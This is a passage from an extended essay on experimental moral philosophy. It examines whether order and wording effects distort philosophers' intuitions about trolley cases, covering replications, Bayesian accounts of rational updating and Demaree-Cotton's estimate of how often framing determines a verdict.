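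Familiarity with the topics did not reduce the effects either. About 77% of the philosophers said they already knew about trolley problems and double effect, and 62% knew about framing effects. Fewer claimed expertise (20% on trolley problems and double effect, 13% on framing effects) or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment (40% and 26%, respectively). None of these groups showed smaller effects than the remaining philosophers, and most of the differences were in the direction of larger effects.

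The ethics specialists shifted the most. When Switch came first, 26% of them rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman caution against reading much into this difference, because they made many comparisons and it falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

They also had too few people in these subgroups to detect anything but a very large difference. Their tests had an 80% chance of finding a difference only if its odds ratio was at least 1.3 to 1.5, depending on the comparison. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, and the odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Because of how Schwitzgebel and Cushman coded their variables, this ratio has to be raised to the fourth power to compare the order effects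 in two subgroups. Even a ratio of 1.3 therefore means that the order effect must be nearly three times as large in one subgroup as in the other (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). In the whole sample, presenting Push before Switch multiplied the odds of equal ratings by only about 2.6. So the tests could have missed a difference even if order had had no effect on the philosophers who claimed expertise.

This limitation matters less for two results. The shift from 26% to 56% among ethicists is significant by itself (p = 0.004), so ethicists as a group are not immune. The "die" wording also multiplied philosophers' odds of choosing the risky option by nearly eight, an effect so large that complete immunity among self-described experts would have been easy to detect.

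The effect on principles did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch had come first, and 62% did when Push or Drop had. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in the opposite direction to 6 points in the original direction, which rules out a shift as large as the 16 points found in 2012, at least under the new conditions. The new questionnaire omitted the moral luck and action-omission cases and put the disease and meltdown choices between the trolley cases and the question about principles, and half of the respondents were in the reflection condition. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original and did not know of the earlier research, which is too few to determine whether the effect replicates under conditions like those of 2012.

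Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find one effect on principles, when they asked whether it is better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read Drop said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. This suggests that philosophers' principles may still follow the cases they have just read, but it isn't evidence of an order effect, because the two groups had read different cases.

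Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the overall result surprising. They still expect that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson would give the same verdicts on Push and Switch in either order, but they report no evidence yet of a level of expertise at which the effects become smaller.

### Other influences on philosophers' verdicts

The best-supported effects are those of order and of "saved" versus "die" wording. The evidence for other influences is more mixed, and some of the best-known findings have not held up.

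Tobia and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgments about a case depend on who the agent is. They gave 62 philosophers at a conference, and 40 undergraduates, a case by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. He offers to free the others if a visitor kills one of them. Some participants read that the visitor was "you" and others that he was "Jim". Among the undergraduates, 19% thought "you" had an obligation to shoot, compared with 53% for "Jim". The philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim".

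In their second experiment, Tobia and colleagues gave Switch to 49 philosophers. Flipping the switch was judged permissible by 89% when the person flipping it was "you", but by only 64% when it was "John". In an earlier study of undergraduates by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, the figures were 65% for "you" and 90% for "John". Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are no steadier.

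The change from "Jim" to "you" might be morally relevant, but a more basic problem is that the effect may not exist. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann included it in a much larger experiment, described in their guest post on Daily Nous, and found no significant effect in moral philosophers or lay people. They also mention another failed replication. In the original experiments, the differences ran in opposite directions in the two groups, which can easily happen with small samples.

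Similar doubts apply to an experiment in which a "clean" smell of Lysol, a disinfectant, influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, but again in the opposite direction. This is a priming effect, in which an incidental stimulus supposedly alters a later judgment. Knobe (2025) distinguishes priming from framing effects in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. Studies of cleanliness have generally replicated badly, so the smell experiment should not add to anyone's doubts about philosophers.

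In 2020, Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer tested whether irrelevant options influence moral judgements. Philosophers, like other participants, were more willing to endorse killing one person to save nine when they had five alternatives than when they had six. Adding an option that nobody should choose gives no reason to change one's mind about the others. The experiments also found order effects in philosophers, adding confirmation from a different research team.

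Horvath and Wiegmann's larger experiment tested five effects in moral philosophers and lay people, using a single scenario for each. In the Focus scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that diverts it, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The other scenarios tested the "saved" and "die" wordings of the disease problem (Prospect), the mental grouping of costs and benefits (Accounting), the agent's identity (Perspective) and the addition of an inferior option (Decoy).

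Across the five scenarios combined, framing had a significant effect in both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not significant. The results for single scenarios are given below. To pass the looser test, ratings only had to move in the predicted direction.

| Scenario | Moral philosophers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | No significant effect | Significant |
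| Prospect | Significant | Significant |
| Accounting | Significant only on the looser test | Significant only on the looser test |
| Perspective | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Decoy | Significant only on the looser test | Significant only on the looser test |

Horvath and Wiegmann regard Focus as a case where moral philosophers have a real advantage. Schwitzgebel asked them whether the smaller effects for philosophers would survive a correction for the number of comparisons. Wiegmann replied that the advantage on Prospect would survive and the one on Focus would not, although he would bet on the Focus result replicating. If the advantage on Prospect is real, it conflicts with the 2015 experiment, in which the wording affected philosophers at least as much as other academics. This may be because Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with lay people rather than with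 other academics, and a difference between those groups might come from education in general.

Horvath and Wiegmann think that even if philosophers have some real advantages, these do little to help the expertise defence, because nobody can tell by reflection alone which effects philosophers resist. At best, experiments could show that philosophers are less affected by a particular factor in particular circumstances, which is a much narrower claim than Ludwig's comparison with mathematicians suggests.

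Two more recent studies outside moral philosophy support the same conclusion. *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (Daily Nous, 2022) describes work by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot, who found that philosophers and lay people habitually encounter different language. This difference did not make philosophers less prone to a related bias, or their judgments noticeably more accurate. *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (Daily Nous, 2023) reports on researchers who looked for a general skill with thought experiments among people studying philosophy. They found changes only in specific areas, and not across all the cases within an area. If that holds for ethics, learning to think carefully about punishment may not improve a student's judgments about trolley cases.

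There appear to be no framing or order experiments on bioethicists, who advise hospitals and public bodies on real decisions. Their judgments could be steadier because they see similar cases repeatedly.

### What the experiments might have missed

Rini argues that philosophers and lay people do different tasks in these experiments. Lay people meet Push and Switch for the first time and have to work out an answer, while a philosopher who has taught the cases for years should remember hers. It would be strange, for example, for Peter Singer to say that he needed to think about whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to relieve global poverty. The order of the questions should not alter a memory, so the order effects in philosophers are puzzling.

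Rini considers four possible explanations for the philosophers' results: the respondents may not have been real philosophers, they may have read carelessly, they may never have formed an opinion about the cases, or their opinions may vary from one occasion to another. She doubts the first two, and information from Schwitzgebel supports her doubts. Most of the philosophers in the 2012 study responded within days of an email to their departments, and the median respondent spent 40 seconds on the first case and 34 on the second.

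That leaves philosophers who have no opinion about the cases and those whose opinion changes. Rini argues that neither group threatens philosophical practice as long as its members do not claim reliable intuitions about the cases. The shifts could all come from philosophers who would never base a theory on their verdict about Switch.

The 2015 questions about familiarity and stable opinions were partly a response to an early version of this argument. Participants who claimed stable opinions showed order effects of about the usual size. Rini replies that the question was a poor one, because academics don't like to describe their professional opinions as unstable and nothing in the questionnaire indicated that doing so might be respectable. She would rather test philosophers who use particular intuitions in their work and consider them reliable.

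This would be a better experiment, but a difficult one, because very few people have published repeatedly on trolley cases. Schwitzgebel expects that Frances Kamm, who has done so, would give steady answers. But he points out that the reception of her work depends on graduate students and professors who do not write on the subject, and whose intuitions determine whether her examples convince them. Rini's premise that experts answer from memory also needs evidence, since memory can be malleable too.

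Another limitation is that people chose whether to answer the emails. In the 2015 experiment, they knew that the study concerned philosophers' judgments about moral dilemmas, and a third of the philosophers had heard of earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley cases. Self-selection cannot explain a difference between two orders, because respondents were randomly assigned an order. But the judgments of philosophers who took part may be more or less stable than those of philosophers who did not, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the profession as a whole.

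Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood doubt that order effects matter to philosophy outside the laboratory, because reading two cases in a questionnaire is unlikely to change anyone's beliefs for long. Schwitzgebel agrees that the influence is temporary, but he thinks that if a philosopher's verdict can change from one month to the next, it is a poor foundation for a theory.

Order may also have had a lasting influence through the literature. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that philosophers find it permissible to divert the trolley in looping cases partly because Thomson introduced Loop in the context of Switch. He showed a class of undergraduates a case like Push, followed by a looping case of his own, before they had seen Switch. In a show of hands, most of those who gave an opinion thought it impermissible to kill the one person in the looping case. Schwitzgebel reports that he and Cushman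 took a preliminary look at published trolley papers and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present their cases and the views they defend. Neither result establishes much either way.

### Skill in argument

Defenders of philosophers' expertise can also accept most of the experimental results. Rini distinguishes the claim that philosophers have better intuitions from the claim that they make better use of them. Philosophers might be as prone to framing effects as anyone else, but better at recognising which intuitions to discard. Experiments that change the order of two cases and record the ratings test only the claim about better intuitions.

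Rini links the claim about better use to John Rawls, who in 1951 restricted the evidence for moral theories to what he called considered judgments. These are judgments about cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to arise in ordinary life. The judge must attend to the facts and feel certain. The judgment must be stable over time and between people, and must not come from consciously applying an ethical theory. Many verdicts on trolley cases do not meet these conditions. Rawls at first excluded hypothetical cases altogether, although he later dropped that requirement. On this view, if a philosopher's rating of Switch depends on what she has just read, it is a passing reaction that she should not use as evidence anyway.

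Some independent evidence suggests that philosophers reason well. Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence.

A survey described on the Ethical Psychology blog draws a similar distinction, between the capacity for moral analysis and the capacity for moral judgment. The vast majority of the philosophers who responded believed in moral expertise of some kind, and only a small minority thought that philosophers have no advantage in either capacity. Leiter Reports' *An empirical study of philosophers’ views about “moral expertise”* (2021) notes that moral philosophers rate philosophers' capacity for judgment more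 highly than analytic philosophers do. This confidence is not evidence of skill, particularly as the philosophers who claimed stable opinions in the 2015 experiment gave judgments no more stable than the rest.

The claim that philosophers use intuitions better is harder to test, but the questions about double effect test it in part. A philosopher who knows how to handle unreliable intuitions should not adopt a principle just because of the order in which she read two cases. Many philosophers seemed to do that in 2012, but not in 2015, when the study had more participants and somewhat different materials. The evidence against philosophers' use of intuitions is therefore much weaker than the evidence against the intuitions themselves.

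If philosophers' advantage lies in argument, it helps them only as far as they can tell which of their verdicts are unstable. Neither familiarity with framing effects nor an instruction to consider other descriptions reduced the shifts, so introspection is probably a poor guide. A philosopher could instead check her verdicts by revisiting a case on different days and in different orders. Until then, the experiments give her little reason to trust her verdict on Switch much more than the verdict of an academic in another department.

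## Why judgments shift, and whether the shift is a mistake

Whether an order effect is a mistake depends partly on what causes it. A philosopher who judges Switch before and after reading Push may reach different verdicts. The later verdict may be the better one if Push taught her something about Switch, but she should disregard it if Push only upset her.

Any explanation of order effects has to account for why, in most trolley experiments, people rate Switch more harshly after Push, while their ratings of Push hardly change after Switch.

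### What carries over from one case to the next

*Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann 2014) explains the shift by the causal structure of the cases, and this explanation has the most experimental support. In Switch, the bystander's act has two effects on separate causal paths, the rescue on the main track and the death on the side track. In Push, there is a single path, and the hiker's death is the means of the rescue. A reader can therefore see Switch either as saving or as killing, but can't see Push as saving without also seeing the killing. Wiegmann and Waldmann compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing in which most people see four prongs, but see three if they have just looked at a similar, unambiguous drawing.

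On this theory, a first case changes people's judgment of a second if they normally rate the two cases quite differently and the causal path that stood out in the first is also available on its own in the second. Both conditions hold when Push comes before Switch, because Switch contains a path that leads to a death without passing through the rescue. When Switch comes first, the path that stands out leads to a rescue without a death, and Push has no such path.

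They tested the theory in six online experiments, mostly asking people to rate from 1 to 6 whether someone should perform an act. The most informative experiment used a case called PosPush. Three people are standing on the track, and a bystander can save them only by pushing them off it. The train then kills one person further down, whom their bodies would have shielded. As in Push, one person dies and three live, but here the rescue comes before the death. PosPush averaged 4.27 when it came first and 4.34 after Push, while Push averaged 2.08 when it came first and 2.20 after PosPush. Neither case affected the other, although their ratings were more than two points apart.

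PosPush did seem to raise the rating of Switch slightly, from 4.28 to 4.69, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. In another experiment, Wiegmann and Waldmann replaced the trolleys with a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. In one version of the fire story, a bystander uses an injured man as a battering ram to free three trapped people. In the other, he presses a button that removes the oxygen from a hallway, which puts out the fire but suffocates the injured man. Across all three stories, cases like the button version averaged 3.87 when they came first and 3.33 when they followed a case like the battering-ram version. Ratings of the battering-ram type barely changed. The pattern was similar whether or not both cases came from the same story.

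Finally, they asked people to rate the acts from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while Push scored about 2.5 in both positions. This supports the theory's central assumption that Push changes how people classify flipping the switch.

Another explanation is that people want to be consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested in 2012 that people who have just condemned pushing feel pressure to condemn another act with the same result. Approval of flipping the switch is a weaker intuition and cannot overcome the aversion to pushing. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the related idea that judgments are more stable when people are confident in them. They increased the number of people at risk from three to 1,000, which raised the initial rating of Push to 3.08, near the middle of the scale, and that of Switch to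 4.94. If the idea were right, the rating of Switch should have changed less than that of Push. But it fell to 3.66 after Push, whereas the rating of Push did not change significantly. This test was indirect, because they inferred confidence from the ratings instead of asking about it.

Consistency can also be a good reason to change one's mind. Campbell and Kumar interpret order effects as signs of "consistency reasoning", in which people notice that they have judged similar cases differently and revise the judgment that is harder to defend. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, object that Campbell and Kumar have no evidence favouring this explanation over its rivals. Participants' answers don't fit it well either. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, people usually carried an initial disapproval over to the other case, as consistency would require,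 but not an initial approval, even though the order doesn't change how alike the cases are.

Wiegmann and colleagues speculate that the asymmetry arises because prohibitions need reasons and permissions usually don't. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives will have a reason, but nobody explains why other people are allowed to breathe. Someone who first condemns pushing may therefore settle on a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply it to Switch as well, while someone who first approves of Switch has no rule to carry forward.

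The third explanation is emotional carry-over. In brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and colleagues, cases like Push were more likely than cases like Switch to activate regions associated with emotion. Distress from Push might linger and make Switch seem worse, whereas calm reasoning about Switch would not soften the reaction to Push. But then Push should also have lowered the ratings of PosPush. A defender could add that distress affects only cases that evoke no positive feeling, though this assumption was not part of the original explanation.

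Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, looked for order effects in cases that provoke less emotion. Their first attempt replaced Push with a trapdoor version. The gap between the two cases depended on the order, but the change in each case alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2015 data from Schwitzgebel and Cushman are clearer. Although Drop involves no physical contact, presenting it before Switch multiplied the odds of equal ratings by 2.7, compared with 2.6 for Push.

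Mihailov and colleagues then replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it towards a single cup. In the other, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. When 311 people rated whether the person should do this, they rated diverting as less acceptable after throwing (d = 0.45), and throwing as more acceptable after diverting (d = 0.27). People are unlikely to be very upset about a teacup, so this result counts against emotional carry-over. It also poses a problem for the causal-structure explanation, because throwing the cup offers no path to a rescue without breakage, yet the rating for throwing rose. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that the first rating may act as an anchor for the second, but they describe the result as a puzzle that needs replication.

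The fourth explanation is that people change their belief in a principle. Horne, Powell and Spino argued in 2013 that Push is a counterexample to something many people believe, roughly that one should save as many lives as possible. On their account, reading Push weakens that belief, and with it the case for flipping the switch, while reading Switch leaves the belief largely unchanged. In 2015, Horne, Powell and John Hummel tested Transplant, in which a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs, and found that this single counterexample could produce a stable change in a moral belief. Horne and Livengood (2017) point out in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that the experimenters hid the belief and the dilemma among many others and labelled only the ends of the rating scale. Participants would therefore have found it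 hard to remember their earlier rating and adjust it on purpose.

Belief in a principle probably does change, but this can't be the whole explanation. PosPush also involves one death for three lives, so if Push weakened people's belief in saving the most lives, their ratings of PosPush should have fallen too. None of the four explanations covers Troop and Lagnado's lifeboat cases, where a rating moved away from the rating of the previous case. Several processes probably contribute, and causal structure is the best supported of them for cases in which people die.

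### Could a rational person show an order effect?

Comparing cases is a normal way to argue about ethics. Wiegmann and Waldmann mention an advertisement against film piracy that shows someone stealing a car and then a television, in the hope that viewers will see downloading a film as theft. A viewer who changes her mind has not necessarily made a mistake. Horne and Livengood think philosophers have been too quick to assume that earlier cases are irrelevant to later ones.

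Suppose Ann and Ben each divide their credence among three views. On the first, one should save the most lives, so flipping the switch and pushing are both permissible. The second is the doctrine of double effect, on which only flipping the switch is permissible. The third is a flat ban on killing, which rules out both. Each starts with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in these views, and so has a credence of 0.8 that flipping the switch is permissible.

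Ann and Ben each treat their intuition about a case as evidence. Suppose that pushing would strike them as wrong with probability 0.9 if double effect or the flat ban is true, and 0.2 if the first view is true. Flipping the switch would strike them as permissible with probability 0.9 if either of the first two views is true, and 0.2 if the flat ban is true. Ann reads Push first, and it strikes her as wrong. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her three credences by 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 to get 0.08, 0.36 and 0.18, then divides each by their sum, 0.62, so that they add up to 1. Ben reads Switch first, and it strikes him as permissible.

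| Credence that… | Before reading | Ann after Push | Ben after Switch | Either after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One should save the most lives | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Double effect is true | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A flat ban on killing is true | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Flipping the switch is permissible | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Ann is right to be less confident than Ben that flipping the switch is permissible, because she has read Push. Even after she also reads Switch, her credence is 0.92, while Ben's was 0.95 when he had read only Switch. So if an experimenter asks about each case as they read it, their answers about Switch will differ without either being irrational. But once Ben has also read Push, his credence must match Ann's. This doesn't depend on the invented numbers, because multiplication gives the same result in either order.

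The agreement requires both readers to have the same evidence. If reading Push makes flipping the switch seem wrong to Ann, her evidence differs from Ben's. She could still correct for this if she knew that Switch tends to look worse after Push, just as someone who has carried a heavy suitcase can allow for the next one feeling light.

The difference between Ann's and Ben's first answers about Switch is an example of what Horne and Livengood call an updating effect, because Ann and Ben gave those answers before they had seen everything. A genuine ordering effect is a difference that remains after everyone has seen the same material. Horne and Livengood argue that updating effects are well documented but are no reason by themselves to think a judgment unreliable, and that the evidence for genuine ordering effects is weak.

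They also argue that a rule against trusting any judgment that shows a genuine ordering effect would exclude too much, because perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning are all sensitive to order. This is a good objection to the view that a single order effect makes a source worthless. It has less force against the view that moral intuitions merely deserve less weight, since the size and frequency of the effects can differ between sources. People who know that the middle of a list is hard to remember can trust their memory less for those items and still rely on it for the rest.

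There is a more technical way to make order matter. Moral impressions are often uncertain, and Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for learning from uncertain evidence. If an experience changes someone's credence in a claim e, their new credence in any other claim p is

Cr_new(p) = Cr_old(p | e) × Cr_new(e) + Cr_old(p | not e) × Cr_new(not e).

Jeffrey's rule takes the new credence in a proposition e as its input, whatever the old credence was. Suppose a person starts at 0.5, and one experience sets that credence to 0.7 while another sets it to 0.4. The person ends at 0.4 or 0.7 depending on which comes last. The order seems to matter rationally here only because the experiences differ in strength between the two orders. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies the odds of e by 0.67, while moving from 0.7 to 0.4 multiplies them by 0.29. If each experience multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the order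 makes no difference.

Horne and Livengood doubt that evidence always comes in separate pieces like this. They discuss Lange's example of a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. They ask whether the child has two pieces of evidence or one, a laugh that turned into a scowl. If the order is part of what she learned, she can reasonably respond to it, since a scowl after a laugh may mean something has just gone wrong. But when an experimenter randomises the order of two trolley cases, the order carries no information about whether flipping the switch is permissible.

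### Whether the experiments fit this picture

Some of the lay data fit this pattern. In the example, people who find pushing wrong should become less favourable to flipping the switch, and people who find it permissible should become more favourable. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, all five people who accepted pushing at the start later approved of flipping the switch, while most of those who rejected pushing did not.

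The size of the effect is harder to explain by learning. Ann's credence after both cases is only slightly lower than Ben's after one, whereas in that experiment the majority view of Switch reversed. Ratings are not credences, and other starting points would give a larger drop, but only if people began with considerable credence in a flat ban on killing or found Switch very unclear. Neither is likely for most of them, since 85% of the people who judged Switch by itself agreed with diverting the train. Learning probably explains part of the shift in lay people, and the rest may still be error.

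Even a rational shift affects how a verdict counts as evidence. Ann's opinion of Switch already reflects her reaction to Push. If she then treats her verdicts on the two cases as independent evidence when assessing a theory, she counts her reaction to Push twice.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a cleaner test when they asked both groups the same question, about double effect, after they had read everything. In 2012, the order of the cases shifted philosophers' answers, a genuine ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense, but in 2015 it did not. Non-philosophers in 2015 showed a small effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Of those who had read Switch first, 51% endorsed double effect, compared with 58% of those who had read Push or Drop first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had also seen this reversed effect in 2012 and could not explain it. These results show at most a modest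 disagreement between the groups by the end.

Philosophers' verdicts are a much more serious problem for the rational explanation. Most of the philosophers in the 2015 experiment already knew the trolley cases, so they were in the last column of the table before they started. Seeing Push taught them nothing new, so their verdict on Switch should not have depended on it.

Before Ann reads Push, there is a 0.62 chance that it will strike her as wrong and lower her credence that flipping the switch is permissible to 0.71, and a 0.38 chance that it will strike her as permissible and raise that credence to 0.95. The weighted average is 0.8, which is where she started. On a Bayesian view, a rational person can never expect new evidence to raise or lower her credence on average, because she would already have adjusted it. A philosopher who knows that thinking about Push will make her judge Switch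 more harshly should therefore already judge it that harshly, whichever case an experimenter shows her first. Yet judgments shifted no less among the philosophers who said they knew the cases than among the others.

Horne and Livengood suggest, without endorsing the idea, that order may affect how vividly people imagine a case. A philosopher who has just pictured a hiker falling onto the track may picture the death on the side track more clearly, and so notice something she had neglected. Her later verdict would then be better, but the verdict she would have given in the other order would be careless. Either way, everything she knows supports at most one of the two verdicts. The exception is a philosopher who finds the reasons so evenly balanced that either rating is reasonable. She makes no mistake when her rating shifts, but she shouldn't rely much on that rating.

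So even if order effects can be rational, those in philosophers are mostly still errors. Demaree-Cotton's test also applies to them. A judgment is "determined by a frame" if the person would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the frame changed, and for a philosopher who already knows both cases, changing the order changes only the frame.

### What a choice of words can tell a reader

Wording effects may be rational if the two descriptions give readers different information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss a proposal by David Mandel (2014) that people read "200 people will be saved" as meaning that at least 200 will be. In their version of the disease problem, 800 people are in danger, and the gamble offers a one-quarter chance of saving everyone, so it saves 200 on average. If the certain programme saves at least 200, it is at least as good as the gamble. Under the other wording,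 600 people will die in the certain programme. If people read this as at least 600, the programme saves at most 200, and the gamble is at least as good. It would then be reasonable to choose the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two replies to the idea that the two wordings convey different information. First, if they did, the same pattern should have appeared when people saw a wording second, but their answers then moved closer to an even split. Second, experts on framing effects presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so the wording should have affected them less, but it didn't. The first reply is not decisive, because someone who has just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording may have worked out that the numbers are exact, and would then be less affected by the wording. The second is stronger,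 at least for the philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects, because someone who knows the problem has little reason to think that the programme might save a few extra people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that the effects might be rational on some other interpretation.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have proposed a more general explanation. Two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full earlier, so a listener can reasonably take "half empty" as evidence that it was. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient how many people survive an operation, rather than how many die, may be hinting that she recommends it, and it isn't irrational for the patient to respond to that hint.

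This reply works best where the speaker knows more than the listener. In the disease problem, a participant might take the positive wording as a sign that officials favour the programme. The reply works less well for Switch, because the reader already knows that five people will live and one will die if the bystander flips the switch, and the writer has no further facts to reveal. The wording could still hint at the writer's moral opinion, and a student might reasonably give some weight to a teacher's opinion. But a philosopher who writes her own case learns nothing from her choice between "kill" and "save". If her verdict depends on that choice, one of the two possible verdicts is mistaken.

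Mandel's proposal doesn't justify the shift in Switch either, since there is one identifiable person on the side track and people are unlikely to read "one" as "at least one". So the shift between the "kill" and "save" wordings of Switch is more clearly an error than the shift in the disease problem, where some participants may have understood the options differently. For philosophers who know the disease problem, though, the shift there is probably an error too.

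### "Jim" and "you"

Changing the agent in a story raises a different question, because it may change more than the description. Williams used the case about the captain and the captives to argue that it matters morally who does the killing. Jim is a killer if he shoots a captive, but the captain is responsible for the deaths if Jim refuses. A reader might think this makes the "Jim" and "you" versions morally different.

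This doesn't follow from Williams's argument. If agents have a special responsibility for their own acts, Jim and the reader each have it for what they do. So if Jim has no obligation to shoot, neither would a reader in exactly his position. Consequentialists also judge the two alike, because the number of deaths is the same whoever shoots. Different verdicts therefore require some difference between the agents other than their names.

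Demaree-Cotton's objection supplies a reason to judge the two cases differently, since readers know things about themselves that they do not know about Jim. Someone who knows that she could not bring herself to fire the gun may reasonably deny that she is obligated to fire it, yet think that Jim is, because she has no such information about him. She might also have promised never to take a life. Such facts would justify a difference in judgment only for readers who relied on them. An experimenter could test whether readers do so by describing Jim in more detail, or by telling readers to assume that they have the same abilities and commitments as he does.

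Tobia and colleagues' experiments don't show whether readers reasoned this way. Differences in self-knowledge could have produced the opposite patterns in students and philosophers, but there is no obvious reason why they would. Horvath and Wiegmann did not find the effect in their larger experiment, so it may not exist, and if it does, it is not clearly an error. It therefore gives no good reason to trust moral intuitions less.

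## From shifted percentages to an error rate

If most order effects in philosophers are mistakes, and some of those in lay people are too, we next need to know how common the mistakes are. An experiment in which 88% of one group and 66% of another agree with a claim measures the difference between the groups, but someone deciding how far to trust a verdict needs to know the probability that it is false. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that this probability is too high for moral intuitions to be trusted without support. His critics replied that he had never calculated the probability.

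### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The argument that Demaree-Cotton examines has five steps, slightly reworded here:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they are not justified in holding those intuitions unless they can infer them from other beliefs.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions in some circumstances, the intuitions are unreliable there.
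3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that step 3 is true.
5. So in those circumstances, people are not justified in holding their moral intuitions unless they can infer them from other beliefs.

"Unreliable" here means too likely to be false. Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't commit to a cut-off, but he gives two examples. A process that is wrong at least half of the time is unreliable, and a belief is unjustified if it would be reasonable to put the chance that it is false as high as 45%. Almost nobody requires perfection, because even eyesight would fail that standard.

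Demaree-Cotton accepts step 1 for the sake of argument and objects to step 2. A framing effect shows that some people would have answered differently under another frame, but if only one person in a thousand would have, the effect hardly matters. She therefore revises step 2 so that intuitions are unreliable if the frame is sufficiently likely to have determined them. Step 3 then becomes the much stronger claim that this is sufficiently likely in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong wrote that the size and range of the effects showed that the probability of error was too large, but he did not derive a probability from any of the studies.

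She also suggests why the effects may have looked worse than they are. If one wording can lead a reader to judge an act wrong and another can lead her to judge it permissible, one of the two verdicts must be false. People may wrongly conclude from this that such verdicts are right only half of the time. That would follow only if everybody gave the verdict that their wording favours, and most people don't.

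The five steps also don't justify a general doubt about moral intuition. Step 5 covers only the circumstances in which framing has an effect, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong also takes the experiments as evidence about moral intuitions in general. Demaree-Cotton compares this with perception. People are bad at judging distant objects, but that doesn't show that they are bad at seeing in general.

### The 80% estimate

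She subtracts one percentage from the other. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% do under another, she infers that 70% of people would have changed their answer with the frame. In Haidt and Baron's Mazda experiment, 88% of people thought the lie to a friend was worse when the cases were presented in one order, and 66% did when the order was reversed. The difference is 22 points, so by her method 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order.

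She applied this to every relevant study she knew of that asked for a moral judgment and reported the percentages. She left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley cases because, she says, they ask what to do without separating moral from practical considerations. Across the 30 statistically significant effects she found, the share of people who would have given the same answer either way ranged from 60% to 96%, with an average just under 80%. She thinks 80% is probably good enough for an intuition to have some initial justification, though she admits she has only a weak sense of where to draw the line. That figure is well above the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong offered as a clear failure.

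She doubts eight of the lower figures. Four come from experiments that changed the agent from "Jim" or "John" to "you", which may be a morally relevant change. The other four come from the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, which had only 25 people in each order and asked whether Karl "should" act, without repeating at each case that the question was a moral one. Without these eight, the average rises to about 84%.

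She also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than judgments about dilemmas. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or vanish when people have strong attitudes, when the matter concerns them personally, or when they are judging something extreme. Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child, and he is surely right. But few moral theories differ on torturing children, so such judgments do little to help us choose between them.

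Andow thinks 80% may be too high because many of the judgments in her table are comparisons, such as whether two acts are equally bad, and he suspects that order affects comparisons less than ratings of single cases. The results in her table fit this suspicion. Eleven of the 30 concern a verdict on a single case, such as whether turning the trolley is permissible, and on average 72% of people would have answered these the same way. For the other 19, which concern comparisons and general principles, the average is 84%. The two sets come from different experiments, so the gap may have other causes. But most of the verdicts that philosophers cite against a theory are about single cases.

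### What two percentages can establish

The subtraction assumes that a frame moves people in only one direction. In the Mazda experiment, some participants might rate the lie to a friend as worse only when the friend's story comes first, against the general trend. They would offset some of the people who went the other way, and the difference between the groups would hide both. The two percentages, 88% and 66%, are compatible with either of these populations, and with any mixture of the two:

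| How a person would answer | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to friend is worse, in both orders | 66% | 54% |
| Worse only if the stranger comes first | 22% | 34% |
| Worse only if the friend comes first | 0% | 12% |
| Not worse, in either order | 12% | 0% |
| Flip rate | 22% | 46% |

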